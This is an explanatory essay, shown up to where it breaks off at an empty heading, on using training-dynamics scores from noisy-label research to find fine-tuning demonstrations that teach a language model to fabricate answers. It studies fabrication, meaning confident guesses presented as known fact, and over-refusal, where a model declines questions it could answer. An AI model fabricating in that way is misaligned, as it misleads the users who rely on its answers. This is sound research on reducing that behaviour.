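# Using noisy-label training dynamics to find fine-tuning demonstrations that teach fabrication

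## How fine-tuning can teach a model to fabricate

A fabrication is a confident, specific answer that a language model's knowledge does not support, such as an exact birth date for a person who appears nowhere in its training text. Most researchers use the broader term "hallucination". One suspected cause is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written answers. Some of those answers depend on facts the model never learned, and imitating them may teach it to fabricate.

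Developers cannot tell which answers teach fabrication by reading them, but research on mislabeled data may offer a way to find them. Neural networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training, and researchers have used this delay to pick out suspect examples. Language models are also slow to fit facts that are new to them. Training dynamics, the record of how the model's fit to each example changes during training, might therefore point to the answers that teach fabrication, even if all of those answers are true.

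### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or chunks of words). It predicts the next token from the previous ones and repeats this step until it has a complete response (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, when developers train it on an enormous body of text. The pre-trained model is fluent but awkward to use. Yoav Goldberg (2023) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it might respond to a question by answering it, adding more questions, or remarking that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this range of responses. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with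 the response the model should imitate, and continue training on them. Human annotators or other language models write the responses.

The usual training objective is the negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the response so far. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 before averaging. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the loss down, and one full pass through the demonstrations is an epoch. Three epochs is an ordinary amount for SFT, though some experiments run for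 50 to make sure that the model fits everything.

The formula measures only the probability the model assigned to the demonstrator's words, not whether the model had any basis for the response.

### The guessing conjecture

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, illustrate the worry with a demonstration that asks when John Estes was born and gives the answer 1987. They argue that if John Estes did not appear in the model's pre-training data, training it to produce "1987" teaches it to give a plausible year whenever it is asked when an unfamiliar person was born.

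Suppose the model starts with 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100 plausible years. If the year is a single token, 1987 has a probability of 0.001 and the loss is about 6.9. Now suppose the model moves all of its probability onto the years without learning anything about Estes. The probability of 1987 rises to 0.01 and the loss drops to 4.6, because the model has learned to answer birth-year questions with a year. Doing so lowers the loss on every similar demonstration, whoever the person is, so one would expect the behavior to carry over to people the model doesn't know. To remove the remaining loss of 4.6, the model has to memorize each person's birth year separately, because other people's birth years don't predict it.

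Leo Gao described the general problem in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning is an older name for training a system to maximize the likelihood of an expert's demonstrations. Gao considered a demonstrator who has information that the model lacks. Write $h$ for that hidden information and $x$ for what the demonstrator does. The model can match the demonstrator's behavior only on average over everything $h$ might be:

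$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from the left-hand side is the same as drawing a value of $h$ from one's prior and then acting as though one had observed it. In the birth-year case, a model that lacks the year best imitates a person who knows it by picking a year at random and stating it flatly. Gao worried most that this "fails silently", since nothing in the output identifies the year as a guess. Conversely, a model that has more information than its demonstrator will request details it does not need and then ignore them, which Gao considered wasteful and generally less dangerous.

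John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about chatbots in a Berkeley lecture on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News presented under the title *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a pre-trained model to a graph of stored facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. A demonstration that gives the genre of Star Wars as "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report a stored fact if the graph already holds that genre. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a demonstration that answers "Solo" teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more for this reason.

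Goldberg's essay, written the same month, restated Schulman's argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks like summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. He wrote that a model trained on an answer it does not know may memorize that one question-answer pair, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg's view that the argument "provably holds" seems too strong, because the argument depends on which of the two happens, and only experiments can settle that.

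Readers raised two objections in the comments under the essay. One was that Schulman treats the stored facts as fixed. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so perhaps the model learns that the film is called "Solo", much as it would have in pre-training. But Liu and colleagues argue that models learn to answer in the right format before they absorb new facts, and that until then guessing is a quicker way to lower the loss. If so, a model could eventually store the fact but still acquire the habit of guessing along the way.

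The other objection came from a reader who noted that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the SFT versions hallucinated less than both the pre-trained versions and those trained further with reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that the comparison with reinforcement learning pooled several model sizes, and that SFT did better only for the largest, by a small margin. These results do not test the conjecture, because SFT as a whole could reduce fabrication even if some of its demonstrations increase it. A proper test has to vary how many demonstrations go beyond the model's knowledge and hold the rest constant.

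*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan et al., 2026) offers an alternative explanation to learned guessing. It traces errors after SFT to factual forgetting, in which the model loses answers it used to get right. After the model in the study learned that "Bergadena", an invented city-like name, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The effect disappeared when the name was replaced with a meaningless code. This looks like interference between similar entries in memory, and a general habit of guessing would not explain it.

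Fabrication begins before SFT, in pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that even pre-training on error-free text would produce a model that makes errors. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, they expect the error rate to be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that the problem persists because tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Even perfectly cleaning the demonstrations would therefore remove only part of the problem.

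Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that models need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is scored on them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of the most common version, which uses human feedback, as debated. But Goldberg's case against SFT alone assumed that developers do not know what the model knows, and one can challenge that assumption directly.

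### False, unknown and known demonstrations

A demonstration can be false, such as one that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Anyone with an encyclopedia can catch this error. It is ordinary label noise, a wrong target in the training set, and methods for mislabeled data were designed to find it.

A demonstration can also be true, and so pass a fact-check, but state a fact the model doesn't know. This makes it an unknown example. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the question "Where is Benedict located?", whose correct answer is Hubbard County. Google's PaLM 2-S, the model in the study, answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

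The remaining demonstrations are true and known. By the conjecture, these are the ones that teach a model to report what it has stored.

Deciding whether an example is unknown to a model requires a knowledge probe, a test given before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a question as unknown if none of these answers was correct. By that standard, 36% of the question-answer pairs in their dataset were unknown to PaLM 2-S. This figure is an estimate, because a model might hold a fact that did not appear in any of the 170 answers.

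Longer responses mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in a crowd-written dataset into single claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, knew each claim that required knowledge. They classed 79.4% as known, which leaves about a fifth that the model could not reliably recall. Careful curation does not prevent this. LIMA, a small dataset known for its quality, contains a response that cites "Klämbt, 2009" on the migration of glial cells in the brain. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) suspect that the reference is too obscure for a model to have learned in pre-training.

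Whether a demonstration contains unknown facts depends on the model being fine-tuned, while whether it is false does not. A model trained on a lot of neurobiology might learn from the Klämbt response to cite sources it can recall, while a smaller model might learn from the same text to invent citations. The same dataset can therefore be safe for the first model and harmful for the second, and a list of unknown examples compiled for one cannot be reused for the other. Goldberg saw the same problem in training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The weaker model learns to answer questions for which only the stronger one had the facts, and it may also learn to decline questions for which only the stronger one lacked them.

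### Honesty and helpfulness

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. Let $k = 1$ if the model knows the answer and $k = -1$ if it does not. Let $c = 1$ for a correct response, $0$ for a wrong one and $-1$ for an abstention, such as "I don't know". The response is honest when $k \cdot c = 1$. A correct guess on an unknown question gives $-1$, so it does not count as honest.

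Whether a response is honest depends on what the particular model knows. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) warned that a model does not become honest by imitating the responses of a seemingly humble expert. The expert says "I don't know" when the expert doesn't know the answer, but the model doesn't know the same things as the expert.

Helpfulness means following the instruction and giving a substantive answer, which Wu and colleagues describe as "clear, complete, and insightful". When they measured helpfulness, they told the judge, another language model, to disregard whether the answers were true. Measuring helpfulness separately from truthfulness lets one see the trade-off between them.

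A single score for factuality tends to hide that trade. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors at all. Accuracy has the opposite blind spot, as the figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) show for two of its models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
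| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points. It also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Some scores instead favor refusals too much. FActScore, a common measure for long answers, is the average share of a response's claims that a fact-checker can support, and the version that Becker and colleagues used counts a refusal as fully supported. When they rewrote demonstrations to remove unknown claims, the score on 500 requests for biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and those refusals alone account for about 50 of the 76 points. The supported share of the claims that the model did make rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the overall score exaggerates this gain and doesn't reflect the drop in the number of supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561.

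Yang and colleagues handle this by counting both kinds of mistake. Their prudence score is the share of the questions the model could not answer correctly that it now declines to answer. Their over-conservativeness score, which measures over-refusal, is the share of the questions it used to answer correctly that it now declines to answer. The honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, so a model that refuses everything and a model that never refuses both get 0.5.

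### The question in two parts

Knowledge probes work to some extent, but they take a lot of computation. Becker and colleagues needed five probing questions for every claim, two sampled answers to each question, and a stronger model to write the questions and judge the answers. They say that large fine-tuning pipelines will require a less demanding method. A training run already computes a loss for every demonstration, so a signal based on those losses would add very little computation.

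The first part of the question is whether training dynamics can find the unknown examples. The demonstrations a model fits late, or with high loss, may be the ones a knowledge probe would call unknown, or they may merely be false, oddly worded or hard. The second part is whether acting on the flags helps. A developer could stop training before the model fits the flagged demonstrations, or delete or rewrite them, and any of these might make the model more honest, or only more inclined to refuse. Acting on the flags may not help even if they are accurate. When Wu and colleagues removed unfamiliar claims from the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers became more truthful but less helpful.

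## Why wrong labels are learned late, and how unknown facts compare

Most of the evidence on wrong labels comes from image classification, in which a network assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers randomly change some labels in a carefully labeled dataset and record which ones they changed, so they can compare how the network learns the correct and wrong labels. The network usually fits the correct labels first and memorizes the wrong ones later, which researchers call the early-learning effect.

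### Real and random labels

Earlier experiments showed that networks can fit purely random labels, which raised the question of whether they also fit real data by brute-force memorization. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared the two cases in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), and on corrupted versions of both, with random labels or with random pixels in place of the images.

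In one test, researchers trained a network for a single epoch from 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so the easy ones presumably fit a simple pattern that the network learns quickly. With random pixels, error rates varied across examples no more than chance would predict. With random labels, the variation fell in between, which suggests that the network learned a few shared patterns even there.

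In another test they replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on correctly labeled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as it fitted the rest. The boundaries between classes became more intricate during the decline. More of the images lay so close to a boundary that a pixel change too small to notice would have changed the predicted class.

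These measurements describe whole datasets. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked the corrupted examples separately in a small network trained on MNIST, with ten runs at each noise level:

| Labels corrupted | Corrupted examples predicted as their true digit, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
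|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network reproduced the wrong label for at most 3% of the corrupted examples. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, was half complete by epochs 18 to 23, and reached 96% to 98% by epoch 200. The network still learns wrong labels late when four labels in five are wrong, because the wrong labels are scattered over nine digits. Among images of a given digit, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the labels and the true digit gets 20%.

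### Shared and separate gradients

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, offers an explanation based on how training updates the weights. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, and the total gradient is the sum of the gradients of the individual examples. Suppose that the network could fit example $a$ equally well in two ways, one peculiar to $a$ and one that also helps example $b$, and likewise for $b$. The total is

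$$g = g_{a_1} + 2g_{ab} + g_{b_1}$$

The shared part counts twice, so the weights move twice as far in the direction that helps both examples.

The advantage of gradients that point the same way grows with the number of examples. A small step lowers the total loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of $g$. If $m$ examples have gradients of equal length, the squared length of $g$ is proportional to $m$ when the gradients point in unrelated directions and to $m^2$ when they all point the same way. With 100 examples, the loss therefore falls 100 times as fast when the gradients point the same way.

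Training on different pictures of a 7 labeled "7" changes the weights in much the same way. A 7 labeled "2" pushes the weights in a direction that the correctly labeled 7s counteract, and 7s mislabeled "4" or "9" add little to that push. As this would predict, Chatterjee found that a network trained on MNIST with 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels shuffled learned the correct labels faster. His direct comparison of the gradients in the first ten steps gave weaker evidence, which he called "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) later reported that gradients agree more among correctly labeled examples than among corrupted ones.

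Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the effect occurs even in a linear classifier. Their data form two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, centered at $+v$ and $-v$, and a minority of the points have the wrong label. The gradient of the loss for the weights of class $c$ is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(p_{i,c} - y_{i,c})$$

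where $x_i$ is the position of point $i$, $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, and $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if the point has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Every point therefore pulls on the weights along its own position, with a strength equal to the gap between prediction and label.

At the start of training, the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half, so all points pull on the weights equally hard. If 20% of the labels are wrong, those points pull away from the right separator while the other 80% pull toward it. The net pull toward the right separator is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what it would be if every label were correct. The classifier therefore improves, and starts to assign even mislabeled points to their true class.

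Once the classifier gives the true class 95%, the mislabeled points influence training more than the correct ones. A correctly labeled point now contributes to the gradient with a weight of only 0.05, and a mislabeled one with 0.95. Weighted by their numbers, the correct points contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The classifier can't fit the wrong labels by moving along $v$, because that would spoil its predictions for everything else. But each point also has its own scatter around the center of its cloud, and with nearly as many dimensions as points, the classifier can use that scatter to fit every wrong label individually. Liu and colleagues proved that it eventually does. They saw the same sequence in a 34-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The gradient of a deep network contains the same difference between prediction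 and label.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the theory to a simple two-layer nonlinear network. By the end of an initial stage, the network assigns every training example, including the mislabeled ones, to its true class. Later it fits a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its test error rises. The proof requires the pattern to be strong enough relative to the random part of each example. An exception to the usual order suggests that conditions like this matter.

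Liu and Lu (2026) report the exception in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones at the start of training. Networks often discover the rule behind this kind of arithmetic only long after they have memorized the training set, so the correct answers have no early advantage. But Liu and Lu found the same reversal on MNIST, where the pattern is easy to learn. They attribute it to updating the weights on the entire training set at once, which can make each wrong label affect the update more than each correct one. The reversal shows that wrong labels tend to be learned late, but not always, though it may not carry over to language models because developers normally fine-tune them on small batches.

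### Wrong targets in language-model fine-tuning

Language models show a similar pattern when they classify text. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an early pre-trained language model, on a text-classification dataset with 40% label noise. Early in training, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones, but the difference shrank as the model memorized the noise, so a fixed loss cutoff became less effective at separating them.

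*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers models that generate their answers. The models were GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, all small and old by 2026 standards, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. In some runs, 20%, 30% or 40% of the demonstrations had a wrong target: the opposite sentiment, a random answer from the training set, or an unrelated translation. Other runs had typing or grammatical errors in the prompts.

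With 40% wrong targets, Qwen2-0.5B's sentiment accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% and its question-answering score from 68.0 to 49.7. Errors in the prompts left both scores about the same or slightly higher. Llama-2-7B's sentiment accuracy fell less with wrong labels, from 94.1% to 85.1%, but its question-answering scores were erratic, at 52.2 with 30% wrong targets and 73.9 with 40%.

Wrong targets evidently do more damage than messy prompts, but the comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't show whether the models learned the wrong targets late. It also covers only false demonstrations, in which a random answer contradicted the correct answer in the passage given to the model. A demonstration about an obscure person's birth year doesn't conflict with any information the model has.

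### One birth year in a hundred

From the point of view of a model that lacks the fact, a true answer can be as arbitrary as a random label. In the John Estes example, learning to answer with a year brought the loss down to 4.6. If 100 unfamiliar people, Estes among them, each have a different one of the 100 plausible birth years, a model that knows nothing about the individuals can do no better on average than

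$$-\sum_{k=1}^{100} \frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{1}{100} = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$$

Favoring one year raises the average loss. If the model puts half of its probability on one year and spreads the rest evenly, its loss is 0.7 for one person and 5.3 for each of the other 99, or about 5.2 on average.

The gap between prediction and label explains how training gets to 4.6 and why it then slows down. If each answer is a single token, the model computes a score for every possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Each demonstration changes each score in proportion to the label (1 for the demonstrated answer, 0 for every other) minus the predicted probability. At the start of the example, the model puts 90% on "I don't know" and 0.1% on each year, so each of the 100 demonstrations pushes the score of "I don't know" down by 0.9, for a combined push of 90. Estes's demonstration pushes the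 score of 1987 up by 0.999 and the other 99 each push it down by 0.001, for a net gain of 0.9. The same holds for every other year, so the demonstrations together move the model away from "I don't know" and toward years in general.

Once the model gives each year a probability of 1%, the Estes demonstration raises the score of 1987 by 0.99 and each of the other demonstrations lowers it by 0.01, so the net change is zero. The only remaining gradient depends on the name "John Estes", which no other demonstration shares. Estes's birth year is now much like a random label after a network has learned the general pattern, so the model will probably fit it late.

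Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed a plateau at this level when they trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, each with six facts about a person. One fact was a college major drawn from a list of 100, so a model that knew nothing about the person would have a loss of at least ln 100 on it. The models quickly reached the best average loss possible without knowledge of individuals, then stayed there for a long time before they began to learn each person's major. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

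Part of the delay arose because the models were still developing the attention patterns that connect a name to the facts stored about it during the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. A large pre-trained model already has such patterns, so its delay on unfamiliar people may be much shorter than these experiments suggest.

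The height of the plateau also depends on the kind of question. An unknown yes-or-no fact with both answers equally likely has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7, before the model memorizes it. A full birth date in the invented biographies, with about 200 possible years, 12 months and 31 days, has a loss of about 11.2. A high or low loss can therefore reflect the number of possible answers more than what the model knows.

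### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference is that nothing contradicts an unknown fact. With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, spread evenly over the other nine, a network that has learned the pattern but memorized nothing should give the true class 60% and each of the others 4.4%. Its loss is then 0.5 on correct labels and 3.1 on wrong ones, compared with 2.3 on both for a network that guesses blindly. Learning the pattern therefore raises the loss on wrong labels above that of blind guessing, and gives the network a better answer, the true class. For an unknown birth year, learning the pattern only lowers the loss to that of guessing, because the model has no better answer with which to replace 1987.

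The two cases also differ in what the model learns early. A network trained on random labels learns useful things first and gets worse later, when it memorizes the labels. Demonstrations of unknown facts all train the model to guess instead of saying "I don't know", and it learns this shared change first. If the habit of guessing forms then, a signal based on late learning would correctly flag the Estes demonstration but misidentify when the harm occurred. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the early change or the later memorization contributes more to fabrication.

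Unlike a wrong label, the answer is also true, so a model that memorizes Estes's birth year has learned something of value. True facts tend to be consistent with each other. If the pre-training text mentioned that Estes finished college in 2009, a birth year of 1987 is more likely than 1950, even if the model could not have produced the year when asked. Random labels have no such support, so models may learn some unknown facts faster than they would learn noise.

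Pre-training is another difference. The image networks in these experiments generally started from random weights and had to learn the pattern and the noise in the same run. A language model already knows most of the facts it will ever know when fine-tuning begins, so known answers can have a low loss almost from the first step. This should make unknown answers easier to spot. According to earlier work cited by Yuan and colleagues, BERT also memorized noisy labels much more slowly than a network without pre-training.

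But what a model learned in pre-training also affects its guesses. If it infers a generation from the name John Estes and narrows the choice to 20 years, the loss is 3.0 instead of 4.6. If it puts most of its probability on some other year and gives 1987 only 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had never seen as soon as they learned facts about others. Two equally unknown facts can therefore have very different losses, depending on how much probability the model happens to give the correct answer.

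Lucky guesses matter because the early-learning effect depends on labels having no pattern. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested this with real human mistakes in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image, and released the results as part of a collection called CIFAR-N. The noisiest version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which makes 40.2% of its labels wrong. For comparison, they also generated synthetic labels by mixing up the same classes at the same rates, but without regard to what each picture looked like.

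A 34-layer network memorized the human errors more easily than the synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues explain that people make mistakes on ambiguous pictures, such as a truck that looks like a car, so the wrong label partly follows the pattern the network is learning anyway. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) likewise noted in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that mislabeled images from web searches resemble correct ones more than randomly mislabeled images do. Standard training on the noisiest CIFAR-N labels gave test accuracy 9.0 points lower than training with the matching synthetic noise.

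Some signal remains, though. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the gap was only 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues' training method, which builds on the early-learning effect, even did 1.6 points better on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10 than on the synthetic ones.

Networks learn the pattern in their labels, whether or not the labels are true. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a wrong one, the network learned the pattern "anything except the true digit", and its test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. This supports the idea that a true answer can be learned late if it follows no pattern. It also means that a model can fit an unknown answer early if the question contains clues to it. For example, if a demonstration says that someone with a Polish name was born in Poland, the model may predict the answer well without knowing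 anything about the person, and a loss-based check would probably classify the answer as known.

SFT also often ends after three epochs, whereas memorization on MNIST began around the tenth. Liu and Lu found that larger networks memorize faster, so epoch counts from small image networks don't transfer directly. Even so, SFT may end before the model has fitted many of its unknown examples. Those examples would then have a high final loss but no learning time.

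Finally, an image has one label, whereas a response has many tokens, most of which involve no obscure fact. Suppose a 12-token answer about Estes contains 11 tokens that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9, plus the year, which it predicts with a probability of 0.01. The average loss is 0.48. An answer that states a familiar fact in unusual words, with a probability of 0.6 on every token, has an average loss of 0.51. Ranking by average loss would therefore make the familiar fact look more suspicious than the unknown one.

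## Scores computed from a training run

A detection score reduces each example's training record to a single number for ranking the examples and flagging the most suspicious ones. Researchers designed most of these scores for classification, where each example has one label, but a short factual answer is similar enough to show how they work.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for four epochs and records, after each epoch, the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answer. The model knew one of the two facts below before fine-tuning but not the other:

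| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact: probability | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Unknown fact: probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Known fact: loss | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Unknown fact: loss | 3.91 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Difference in loss | 2.71 | 2.83 | 1.15 | 0.07 |

### Loss at a single point

Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest loss at a chosen point in training and treats the rest as suspect. At epoch 2 the losses in the table differ by 2.83, so almost any cutoff separates the two facts. By epoch 4 the difference is 0.07, which slightly unusual wording could easily produce. The method therefore fails once the model has memorized the unknown facts.

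Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, made the selection part of training. They trained two networks side by side from different random starting weights. For each small batch of images, each network picks out the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. A single network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its mistakes. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so exchanging examples weakens this effect. The share of each batch that they keep at epoch $T$ is

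$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min(T/T_k,\ 1)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels and $T_k$ is 10 epochs. With 45% wrong labels and batches of 128, each network keeps about 99 examples at epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onward. The share shrinks so that the networks drop the wrong labels before they memorize them. On MNIST with 45% of labels wrong, co-teaching reached a test accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

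The formula requires the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. For SFT, a developer could estimate the share of unknown examples by running a knowledge probe on a few hundred demonstrations. The schedule would also have to be much shorter, because a three-epoch run never reaches epoch 10.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, estimate the share of wrong labels from the losses themselves. They divide every loss by the largest one, so that all values lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the values come from two overlapping groups:

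$$p(\ell) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \lambda_k\, \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_k+\beta_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)\Gamma(\beta_k)}\, \ell^{\alpha_k-1}(1-\ell)^{\beta_k-1}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the share of examples in group $k$, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ set the shape of its beta distribution, and the terms in $\Gamma$, the gamma function, make the total probability equal 1. Fitting alternates between two steps. The first uses the current shapes to compute the probability that each example belongs to each group. The second uses those probabilities as weights to recompute each group's share, along with the average loss and spread that determine its new shape. Arazo and colleagues repeat this up to ten times.

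The mixture model outputs the probability that an example belongs to the high-loss group. Suppose the low-loss group contains 70% of the examples and has a density of 0.5 at some loss, and the high-loss group contains 30% and has a density of 2 there. An example with that loss has a probability of 0.6/(0.35 + 0.6), or 63%, of being mislabeled. Arazo and colleagues chose beta distributions over the more common bell curves because the losses on correct labels cluster near zero.

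*Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) applies the same mixture to text classifiers after a few warm-up epochs. The mixture always produces two groups, whatever the reason for the difference between them. If the demonstrations include both yes-or-no questions and full birth dates, the high-loss group may just be the birth dates. Fitting a separate mixture for each type of answer would reduce this problem.

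### Averages over the run

An average over all epochs still reflects the early difference after the final losses have converged. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, compute two such statistics from the probability $p_i^{(e)}$ that a model gives to the label of example $i$ after epoch $e$. Confidence is the mean over $E$ epochs, and variability is the standard deviation:

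$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

In the four-epoch example, the known fact has a mean confidence of 0.77 and the unknown fact has 0.32, even though their final losses are nearly equal.

Swayamdipta and colleagues plotted both statistics for RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model from 2019, on four text-classification datasets. They called examples with high confidence and low variability easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous. Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

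The category of an unknown fact depends on how long training lasts. After two epochs, the unknown fact in the example has a mean confidence of 0.035 and a variability of 0.015, which places it in the hard-to-learn category. After four epochs, its variability is 0.35, higher than the known fact's 0.27, and it looks ambiguous. A developer who inspected only the hard-to-learn examples after a long run would therefore miss unknown facts that the model had memorized.

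Confidence also depends on how many answers are plausible. The area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compares the label with its strongest competitor instead. Let $z_k^{(e)}$ be the network's raw score for class $k$ at epoch $e$, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and let $y$ be the assigned label. Then

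$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(z_y^{(e)} - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(e)}\right)$$

An example with a low value may be mislabeled. If a picture of a bird has the label "dog", training on correctly labeled birds keeps its score for "bird" above its score for "dog", so the margin stays negative until the network memorizes the picture.

The margin at a given epoch is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probability and that of its strongest competitor. If a model guesses evenly, the margin is 0 whether there are two possible answers or 100, although the loss is 0.7 with two and 4.6 with 100. A known answer with a probability of 0.85 and a strongest competitor at 0.05 has a margin of 2.8. A false demonstration that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia might have a probability of 0.01, against 0.90 for Canberra, and a margin of −4.5. Unknown facts should therefore fall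 between false and known ones, unless the model confidently favors some other answer.

Pleiss and colleagues found that the right cutoff varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, flagging every example with a negative AUM would have removed up to 40% of the correctly labeled ones. They stopped recording before the first planned drop in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), because networks tend to memorize difficult and mislabeled examples after that point.

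### When a model learns and forgets

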